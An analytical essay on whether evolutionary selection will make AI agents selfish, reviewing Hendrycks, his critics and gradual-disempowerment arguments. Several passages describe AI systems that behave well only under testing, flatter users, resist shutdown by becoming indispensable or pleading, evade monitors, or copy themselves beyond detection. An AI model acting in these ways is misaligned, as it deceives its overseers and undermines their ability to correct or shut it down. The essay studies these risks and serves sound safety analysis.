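Even a stable pattern may not be enough to carry the calculation forward. According to *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, one can do so without further assumptions if there are only two types, because the average then determines the share of each. With three assistants, many different mixtures have an average of 5.5, and they could change in different ways.

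van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, doubts that the terms always mean anything. He shows that people can write many equations of this kind for the same data. All of them are true, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if the statistical model behind it is right. In his simplest example, one of two parents carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other has neither the gene nor any offspring. A common form of the equation assigns the gene an effect of two offspring. With only two parents, the difference could easily be luck.

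Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child learning the game. He values the equation because it defines selection in a way that applies to anything, but he agrees that it makes no substantive prediction, so his defence doesn't support Hendrycks on this point. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, also defend the equation, as a core that could unify evolutionary biology.

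### Copying and reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber has a more basic objection to treating culture as a population under selection. He thinks people mostly rebuild ideas in their own minds instead of copying them. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, for example, students often write it correctly in their notes. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) uses this example to show how a tradition can stay stable without faithful copying. Its versions keep returning to a form that people find natural or memorable, called an attractor. If each retelling of a story halved the distance between the current version and the attractor, ten retellings would leave less than a thousandth of the original difference. A variant that spread widely would then have few lasting effects, because its descendants would soon look like everyone else's.

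Similarity alone is poor evidence of inheritance. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argues that one item can cause another that closely resembles it without passing on the information that makes them alike. For example, one person's laughter may set off another's, but the second person already knew how to laugh. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White similarly criticises Blackmore for concluding that memes are replicators because people imitate one another. He argues that replication would mean perfect copies.

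Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that the balance between copying and reconstruction is an empirical question and varies from case to case. Parents usually copy a baby's name unchanged from the names already in use, so selection describes the spread of names well. People who retell *Cinderella* change the words but keep the pumpkin coach, which fits Sperber's theory better. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, still sees a real disagreement. He argues that culture spreads mainly through argument, communication and selective trust, which may not have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully.

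The objection has little force for existing AI systems, because a computer can copy a model's file without error. It has more force for new models, because two companies that train on much the same public text may end up with similar systems even if neither took anything from the other.

### Deliberate design

Genetic mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers usually change a product for a reason. Godfrey-Smith says that selection can still act on directed variation, but may then explain less of the result. Boyd and Richerson's models show why by including what they call guided variation, in which people improve an idea before passing it on. This works even if everyone starts with the same idea, whereas selection needs differences. If all three assistants scored 5 and each developer cut its assistant's score by 1, the average would fall to 4 without any selection.

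This matters more for AI because models can be copied exactly. Selection can't favor one identical copy over another, so the differences it acts on come mostly from what developers decide to build and what their training methods produce by accident. If a single model had the whole market, any change in the average value of a trait would come from the transmission term of the Price equation.

Deliberate choice doesn't guarantee the intended result. *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (Wilson, 2024) describes two experiments in which William Muir bred hens for egg production. In the first, he picked the best layer in each group, but these hens were bullies that kept the others from laying. After five generations the hens were attacking and killing one another, and egg production had collapsed. In the second, he bred from all the hens in the best groups, and production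 rose by 160% in five generations. People chose the parents in both experiments, but in the first they were selecting for aggression without knowing it. AI developers who pick whichever model users rate highest could select for flattery in the same way.

Competition can also change a design without any product losing to a rival. Hendrycks describes safety-minded researchers who adopt the habits of less careful rivals because they expect to fall behind otherwise. He treats this as an evolutionary process, although he notes that nobody has been eliminated. Whether it counts as selection depends on which things one treats as parents and which as their offspring.

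Suppose each assistant keeps 1,000 copies, but A's developer sees that users like C and raises A's flattery from 2 to 8. Average flattery rises from 5 to 7. If the new A is a descendant of the old A, every assistant has left the same number of successors, and the whole increase belongs to the transmission term. If the new A is instead a descendant of C, then C has 2,000 successors, B has 1,000 and the old A has none, so the whole increase belongs to the selection term. The Price equation holds under both descriptions, so it can't be used to decide which is right. Sperber's distinction is more helpful. If A's developer trained the new version on C's answers, information from C has spread. If the developer worked out independently that users like flattery, A has become more like C without inheriting anything from it.

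## The case that selection will make AI agents selfish

Even if natural selection can act on AI systems, it might favour good ones. Hendrycks argues that it will mostly favour selfish ones. He makes the case in his 2023 paper and again in the textbook, and it runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
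2. Competition makes this selection strong and leaves people less free to choose which systems spread.
3. Selection favours whatever traits help an AI system spread, including harmful ones.
4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

### Many systems, strong competition

Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single all-powerful one, because buyers want different things. An army, a retailer and a person who wants an assistant will each adapt a model to their own purposes. In the textbook, Hendrycks adds that even a clearly superior model would attract challengers who want its profits. New models resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. AI systems also help write their successors' training data.

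The first premise is easy to accept because many things meet its conditions, but that also means it proves little. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet them, including car designs, musical genres and political parties, and notes that many pose no risk. A car design isn't an agent, and a political party can't exist without people. In an appendix, he adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of the conditions, which AI may not meet if developers keep correcting bad traits.

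A lot therefore depends on how strong the selection is. Hendrycks thinks it will be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard. He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already outweighs safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and was stronger but much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities their developers hadn't predicted. At each step, developers gave up some insight into the system in return for better performance.

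This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up control. Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess, and buyers want a system that does what they ask.

War is a better example of competition limiting choice. In Hendrycks's example, leaders who expect to lose without autonomous weapons are free to refuse them, but may accept a 10% chance of losing control. People who have to win will choose whatever AI systems help them win, so he isn't reassured by the reply that people select these systems much as breeders select dogs.

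### What helps an AI system spread

Being useful helps an AI system spread, and so does being safe, if buyers care about safety. But buyers can only judge by what they see, so a system also gains by merely looking safe or, as Hendrycks adds in the paper, merely looking useful. People who reward an AI system for answers they believe are true also reward it for repeating their mistakes.

Testing doesn't fully solve this. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so the cars passed and then polluted on the road. Hendrycks thinks an AI agent could likewise learn to recognise a test and behave well until it was over. He compares this to human aggression, which has survived thousands of generations of punishment because some aggressive people hold back when they might get caught.

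Suppose developers test 100 versions of an agent. Eighty follow the rules, 10 break them openly, and 10 break them only when nobody is watching. A test that catches every open rule-breaker leaves 90 versions and lowers the share of rule-breakers from 20% to 11%, but the remaining rule-breakers all hide what they do. If secret rule-breaking then gives a version 10% more copies per generation than honesty does, the rule-breakers will outnumber the honest versions after 22 generations. Inspectors could prevent this by removing a little over 9% of the hidden rule-breakers in each generation, which would cancel their advantage.

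An AI system is also more likely to survive if it is hard to switch off. If one system is easy to remove and another is part of a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to keep the second. A system could also survive by making its users fond of it, for instance by imitating a dead relative or pleading with them not to turn it off. These traits would become more common if people kept the systems that had them and deleted the others, even if no system wished to survive.

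### The information's eye view

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins treated organisms as vehicles for their genes, which are what get passed on. Hendrycks extends this "gene's eye view" to anything that carries information, such as a tune, an idea or a computer program, and calls the result the "information's eye view". Information does well if its copies fill a lot of space for a long time. A musical score buried for centuries has lasted but takes up hardly any space, while a hit that everyone soon forgets takes up a lot of space briefly.

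A change that helps a piece of information spread may harm whatever carries it. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own genes, and only mothers pass these on. Suppose a female would normally have three daughters and three sons, but a mutation in her mitochondria gives her four daughters and no sons. She has fewer offspring, but four of them can pass on her mitochondria instead of three, so the mutation spreads. If it spreads too far, there are too few males and the whole population suffers.

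Hendrycks calls this kind of clash between a system and its parts "intrasystem goal conflict". He also finds it in gut bacteria, which help their host until antibiotics disturb the balance and some multiply at the host's expense. Another of his examples is OpenAI, whose board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. An AI agent might split its goal among several sub-agents, which might pursue their own survival or influence instead. People could then give the agent the right goal and still not get what they asked for.

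These examples have different causes, though. The mutation spreads because mitochondria reproduce in a way that the organism's other genes don't, while a boardroom quarrel doesn't require natural selection. A sub-agent could evolve at the expense of the agent that uses it only if it also had its own way of spreading, for example if developers reused it in many other products. Copies that an agent makes for one job and then deletes have no way of spreading. They may still do the job badly or work against one another, but that is a delegation problem familiar from human organisations.

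### Why altruism may not last

Hendrycks imagines a population of foxes that share all their food. During a famine, one fox steals from the common store for herself and her cubs, and they survive while others starve. If the cubs inherit her habit, thieves will make up a growing share of each generation. If 1% of the foxes steal at first and thieves raise twice as many cubs as sharers do, thieves will be 91% of the population after ten generations. Biologists would say that sharing is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it.

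He concludes that altruism is unstable if it lowers an individual's overall fitness. This is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether helping people lowers an AI system's fitness. The foxes that receive food compete with the giver, but an AI product competes with other AI products, and the people it helps decide whether to keep it. Its helpfulness is more like a flower's nectar, which feeds the insects that spread the flower's pollen.

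The foxes are a better model for people who are affected by an AI system but don't choose it, such as the neighbours of a factory it runs. Protecting these people costs the system's owner money and may bring nothing in return, so a less considerate system could replace one that protects them.

Hendrycks also does not expect AI systems to become kinder just because they become smarter. For greater intelligence to protect us, there would have to be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths would have to be good for people, and AI systems would have to act on them. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 34%. The second condition could fail if, for example, an AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure decided that people take up too much space and energy, and replaced them with digital minds.

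### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks's texts use "selfish" in more than one way. In the textbook's technical sense, information can be selfish at the expense of anyone, including rival AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues count a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. *Evolutionary Pressures*, the summary on the textbook's website, predicts AI systems "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing". Natural selection gives good reason to expect selfishness in the textbook's technical sense, but much less reason to expect it in the other two senses.

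Selfish information can produce an unselfish individual, as Hendrycks's own example of a worker bee shows. A bee that stings an intruder dies, which makes it an altruist. But the sting protects its sisters and the queen, who share much of its genetic information, so it helps that information spread, and in this sense the bee is selfish. In the same way, code that makes an AI system devoted to its users could spread because users like devotion, and the code would be selfish only towards the rival code it displaced.

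An AI system that people copy because it serves them well is fit, then, without harming anyone except perhaps its competitors. To get from fitness to danger, the argument needs an extra premise, that the traits which best help AI systems spread also tend to harm people. Some traits do and some don't:

| What the AI system does | Why it spreads | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches well | Pupils learn and recommend it | Rival products |
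| Flatters its users | Users enjoy it | The users, later on |
| Does a clerk's job cheaply | Its owner saves money | The clerk |
| Runs infrastructure that nobody else understands | Switching it off would be a disaster | Everyone who depends on it |

Hendrycks uses cases like the last three to supply the missing premise. Users misjudge the flatterer, the owner who installs the automated clerk isn't the one who loses a job, and by the time people want to remove the system that runs their infrastructure, they can't. These problems are real, but ordinary products cause them too, and societies reduce them with testing, liability and regulation. The premise is plausible for many traits, but it isn't clear that harmful traits will spread faster than helpful ones overall, and we can't work that out from natural selection alone.

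He also makes a more radical argument about the long run, which he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems could rewrite their own goals, some would come to value their own spread above everything else, and they would outcompete any that still cared about beauty, pleasure or people. This assumes that caring about other things is a serious handicap. But an AI system that wanted to help people could also see the value of growing first, and keeping people alive might cost a very advanced economy little. If the system spent enough on people to grow by 4.9% a year while its rival grew by 5%, after a century it would be only about 9% smaller than its rival. Its survival would depend mostly on whether the rival could take its resources, so laws and defences may matter more than the difference in growth.

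### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks's remedies start with the agents' motives. Developers shape these through rewards, which can easily go wrong. He describes a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and later started pushing children in. To avoid relying on one flawed goal, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates delegates from several moral theories and follows what they agree on. If people think utilitarianism is 40% likely to be right, it gets 40% of the delegates. The utilitarians might want to replace people with happier digital minds, but they could drop this in return for the Kantians' support for maximising human wellbeing.

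Other remedies constrain the agent from within. An "artificial conscience" would be a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them, and inspection tools would search the agent's workings for signs of deception. Asking an honest agent about its plans would also help, but not if it had deceived itself, as people sometimes do. In one survey, 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field.

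The remedies outside the agent are institutional, including the AI Leviathan described earlier and regulation modelled on aviation, where deaths in US commercial flying fell by 95% in 20 years. Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder to remove dangerous ones. He admits that every remedy has holes and recommends stacking them like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one covers the gaps in another. This comparison is a little too comforting, because by his own argument the agents that spread will be the ones that get past every remedy.

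In the textbook, Hendrycks suggests either changing the environment, so that competition has less influence on developers, or changing what makes AI agents fit. These are hard to tell apart because fitness depends on the environment. A law that made companies pay for the harm their agents cause would do both, by making harmful agents more expensive to run. This supports his case for regulation, but it also means strong selection isn't bad in itself. If companies mostly copied agents that had passed good safety tests, stronger selection would make AI safer.

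### Losing control without selfish AI

People might lose control even if no AI system became selfish, because selection could act on the organisations that use AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web", which develops much like the autonomous economy described earlier and begins when companies automate management. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they are faster, and eventually they can mine, build and negotiate without people. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water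 and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details of the story. In different versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, banks automate instead of being bypassed, or countries with strict rules loosen them to keep up with laxer ones. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Aligning one company's AI might likewise achieve little if other companies took its place. Critch wants people to work on the agents' preferences and to reduce the pressure to compete.

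The story assumes that companies nearly always make the most efficient change. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. A deeper problem is that an AI loyal to its company's shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still pay them the profits. It would surely also warn them before the oxygen ran out.

A possible answer is that loyalty comes in degrees. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval because rivals' AIs no longer ask. If each decision then lost one ten-thousandth of what the board wanted, and the losses compounded, 63% would be gone after 10,000 decisions. The board could still intervene, but it might not dare to slow down alone. So even with loyal AI, the question remains whether competitors can agree to stop racing.

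Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to states and cultures. They think institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people in order to function. The second reason is easy to miss because institutions have always needed people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

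Like Dafoe, Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that no longer depend on their citizens. They point to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI to police its streets might need its citizens even less. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions can survive a change in revenue source.

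Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

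Selection is part of the argument because companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies without human oversight start with 10% of a market and companies with oversight have the rest. If companies with oversight grow by 3% a year and those without it grow by 8%, the companies without oversight will take about 46 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 53% a year instead, they will take less than six. Imitation could make the change faster in both cases, but with the smaller advantage people would have decades to respond.

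Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but have little influence over a growing economy. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

One objection is that people would notice and use one institution to rein in another. For instance, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also spend their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments still restricted smoking eventually, which gives the objection some support.

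Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios of catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and resistance that would slow AI down. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that destroys it, and fear of AI could similarly set off a political revolt long before AI systems had much power. This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and think that people can still intervene. Jedlička does not promise a good outcome either, because he expects the conflict itself to be disruptive.

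To prevent disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy and culture AI systems control, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind one that didn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

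Both versions differ from the older argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. That argument can start from a single AI system, but the system has to plan. Hendrycks's argument requires a population of systems but no planning, since a trait can spread without any agent wanting it to. He thinks competition would eliminate some of the extreme agents in the older scenarios, because an AI obsessed with making paperclips would lose to rivals without the obsession. The argument from Kulveit and colleagues requires no misbehaving AI, only organisations that do better with fewer people. Learning to make every AI system loyal to its owner would largely answer the argument from instrumental convergence. Hendrycks would still expect competition to reduce that loyalty over time,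 and Kulveit and colleagues would still worry about the people whose work and consent the owners no longer needed.

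## The case that AI systems are bred by people rather than evolving freely

People decide which AI models to train, buy and delete. Hendrycks thinks competition leaves them little real choice, but several critics think selection under human control need not favor selfishness. They see AI systems as more like dogs, which people bred, than like wolves.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised an early version of the objection in April 2023, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He did not see how verbal arguments alone could support a probability of doom above 80%, the figure he attributed to Hendrycks. Biologists and economists have many formal models of selection and incentives, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't used one.

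Cowen named two things that a model should include. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless agent, perhaps in finance, but he doesn't look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants and doubts that everyone else does.

Second, people can offer AI agents contracts. An owner who can't see how hard an agent works can still tie its reward to results. Suppose a project worth 100 succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works and 40% if it shirks, and working costs the agent 10. The owner could sell the project to the agent for 65. The agent would then expect to gain 5 by working (80 − 10 − 65) and lose 25 by shirking (40 − 65), so it works. A risk-averse agent would dislike the 20% chance of paying 65 for nothing, so the owner would have to bear some of the risk,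 which would give the agent less reason to work. Cowen adds that if agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

Contracts are the weaker of Cowen's two ideas because they work only when an agent wants something that its owner can withhold and the agent can't just take. Even he expects them to work only for a while.

His first idea can be written as a small model. Suppose a ruthless agent earns its owner an extra *g* by cutting corners, but costs the owner an average of *h* by cheating them. If owners trace only a share *d* of that cost to the agent, it looks better than an honest one by *g* − *dh*. People copy whatever looks better, so ruthlessness spreads if *d* is below *g*/*h*. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 10, owners must trace at least 20% of the cost to the agent to stop ruthlessness from spreading.

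Hendrycks's worries fit into the same formula. Agents that hide what they do lower *d*. Hard competition raises *g*, because a small edge may decide whether a company survives. If *g* rises to 6, owners have to notice 60% of the damage to cancel the agent's advantage. The formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless a law makes the owner pay for it. Agents that copy themselves would add a term *r* that no buyer controls. If owners notice half the damage, a ruthless agent with *g* = 2 is at a disadvantage of 3, but it would still spread if *r* were above 3.

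The model shows that Cowen was asking for something feasible, but it doesn't show who is right, since nobody has measured these quantities. It also shows that his point about pleasing people can be true even while ruthless agents spread.

### Degrees of Darwinism

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the fullest reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that these conditions are a bare minimum and that populations which meet them can evolve in very different ways.

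They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension is a feature that affects how selection works. Paradigm cases, such as most animals, lie in one corner, and marginal cases lie further away.

One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how far reproduction is limited to special cells, as it is in animals but not in slime moulds. A third is whether small changes in design make small differences to fitness, because a population can't improve step by step if such changes often ruin the design. A fourth is how much an individual's success depends on its own features. An assistant that spreads because its maker installs it on every phone would score low on this fourth dimension.

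Boudry and Friederich list several marginal cases. Empires can outgrow their rivals, but they have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, so there are no new variants to select from.

AI systems differ from the paradigm in several ways:

| Feature | Paradigm case | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Largely engineers, who partly foresee the effects |
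| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, buyers and regulators |

Not all of these differences are reassuring. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when ideas pass freely between lineages, because the branches of the family tree no longer stay separate. But they note that bacteria also swap genes between lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. A trick that helps an AI agent evade its monitors could likewise spread faster if developers borrowed from one another.

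The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. A breeder who foresees trouble can drop a variant that is doing well today, which blind selection can't do. People can use foresight both when they create variants and when they choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more. Even if every change were random, the results would depend on what people selected for.

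### Breeding for docility

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons and other domesticated species because breeders had already shown what selection could do. He distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders aim at a result, from "unconscious" selection, in which people keep their favourite animals without planning to change the breed. He then argued that nature could do the same without anyone choosing.

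The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems pass easily, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. People built GPT-5, for example; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

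Domestication can reverse the usual effect of selection. In the wild, an animal that fights for food and territory often leaves more offspring, whereas a dog that bites people may be put down before it can breed. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems are under selection. He then concludes that they will become selfish, which is what we would expect from blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions can hold under either kind of selection, but they argue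 that the difference is crucial for predicting what kind of AI will result.

This is a strong objection to the short version of the argument, in which selfishness follows directly from Lewontin's conditions. It is weaker against the longer version, in which Hendrycks gives separate reasons to think that people will choose badly.

They also think it is misleading to call information selfish when people do the selecting. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like floppy ears and breed for them. This explains the ears without supposing that the dogs' genes trick breeders into copying them.

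A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry (2025) adds in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same paper, that even hostile states would not want weapons that turned on their makers. That is a reason to expect the weapons to be loyal, but they could still be terrible for everyone else.

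In the same essay, Boudry points out that breeders never removed all of the wolf's instincts from dogs, and that cattle still kick when frightened after thousands of years of domestication. He thinks AI developers should go further and aim for systems with no instinct for self-preservation at all. This should be easier because AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from text by people, who did evolve, so developers still have something like wild instincts to remove. Boudry himself attributes some of the models' bad behaviour to their learning from human text.

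### Whether a ruthless market rewards docile products

Fierce competition between companies does not necessarily make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its security failures and led to costly legal settlements. They also cite nuclear power. Critics expected it to become more dangerous as operators cut costs, but it now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

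Aviation is an easy case in the small model. Everyone hears about a crash, so *d* is high, and the victims include the airline's own customers. An AI agent that quietly misleads a company's suppliers differs in both respects. Nuclear power is better evidence for regulation than for markets. Boudry himself says that, apart from the technology, it became safer mainly because the public feared radiation, and he complains that the resulting rules have made reactors slow and expensive to build.

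Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI differs from these technologies. First, it has far more uses. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and check each one, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose AI system. They reply that wide use also means many kinds of tests and rules, none of which would favour selfishness. This is true of the tests, but wide use also gives an agent more opportunities to gain from behaviour that no test covers.

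The second difference is that developers don't understand how their models work inside. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years and still produced tame animals. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, and they mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. Muir's first experiment with hens, in which picking the best layers produced vicious birds, is a bigger problem for their argument. Muir controlled which hens reproduced, so his flock was domesticated by their definition, but he was still selecting for aggression.

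### Agents that only look tame

Breeders can only select for what they see, so an agent that understood its situation might behave well until people had approved it. Hendrycks raises this possibility, and Boudry and Friederich agree that such a selfish agent would undermine its own domestication. But they think the argument risks being circular, because an agent that hides its selfish motives must already have some. For selection to produce those motives, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

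The charge of circularity works against a story that starts with a scheming agent, but not against one in which some variants happen to misbehave only when nobody is watching. If testers remove the variants that misbehave openly, those that misbehave only when unobserved make up a larger share of what remains, whether or not any of them planned to deceive. The second reply is better because developers do retrain models when they find bad behaviour, but it holds only as long as they find it quickly enough.

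A reader of Boudry's later essay made a similar point by comparing an AI system to a child whom adults punish for taking cookies. The child learns not to get caught, but still wants cookies. Boudry replied that the comparison assumes what it should prove, because evolution gave the child a taste for sugar long before anyone punished it, whereas an AI system has no such underlying desire unless someone programs it in or selection produces it. The reader answered that training could also create wants, since wanting a result is often the best way to achieve it. A chess program doesn't need to want to win, he said, but a system better than all others at growing an economy probably would need to want growth.

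Forum readers also disagree about how long evolution would take. In a discussion of *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, one reader accepted that a very large population of AI systems would, given enough time, end up optimised for its own propagation. He didn't find this very worrying, because he expected other selection pressures to matter more in practice. He noted that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, but that the timescale matters. It is fair to ask Hendrycks for a timescale, since he predicts the direction of change but not its speed.

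A remaining problem for Boudry and Friederich is that foresight belongs to individual breeders, and a market has many of them. Each company may know exactly what it is selecting for while nobody chooses the overall result, which is the chapter's point about steering agents and steering systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce outcomes nobody intended, but they deny that this makes selection blind in the way that breeds selfishness. They are probably right that competition wouldn't produce an animal-like drive to survive, but it could still produce agents that serve their owners at everyone else's expense.

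### Going feral

Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own become feral. AI systems would become feral in the same way if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, they could start to evolve by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous, because many generations of competition for computing power and money could produce systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

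Boudry and Friederich's example is "Robotic Park", which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined as a way for an army to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory behind an enormous wall, and the winners use its 3-D printers to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems might escape by accident.

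They add that AI systems outside human control need not evolve blindly, because a very intelligent system could plan its own improvements. They ask why it would leave these to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This argument is convincing if there is only one such system, but with thousands of rivals, each might plan its successors well and still be unable to control which lineages survived.

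Boudry says that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before, and that Friederich worries less about evolution producing selfish AI, though Friederich still worries about other disasters.

### The warning about evolvable AI

On April 20, 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a warning about "evolvable AI" from two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The three researchers think it may emerge soon.

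In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, variants compete in an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI.

In Tierra, a small simulated ecosystem, short computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites evolve that exploit other programs, and then parasites of those parasites. None of these programs is intelligent, which is one reason the three researchers expect danger before AI reaches human level. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems also use resources that people need, so an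 efficient self-copying system could do harm just by growing. In the model sketched earlier, this danger corresponds to a large *r*, the term for agents that copy themselves, and *r* can be large even if the agents aren't intelligent.

They also expect AI to evolve much faster than animals do. An animal's offspring don't genetically inherit what it has learned, but an AI system could give its successors everything it has learned. It could also design improvements instead of relying on random mutations.

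Trying to control such a population could make it harder to control. Suppose a billion copies of a program are loose on the internet, and a thousand of them are harder to detect. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the hard-to-detect ones, and the survivors then multiply twentyfold. The ordinary copies fall by four fifths each round, while the hard-to-detect ones double. After six rounds there are about 64,000 of each. The defenders have cut the total by more than 99.9%, but the hard-to-detect half will go on doubling. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

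Breeding doesn't reassure the three researchers either. Farmers chose traits such as wool and milk, which don't help a sheep or a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes a passage in which they also object that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking.

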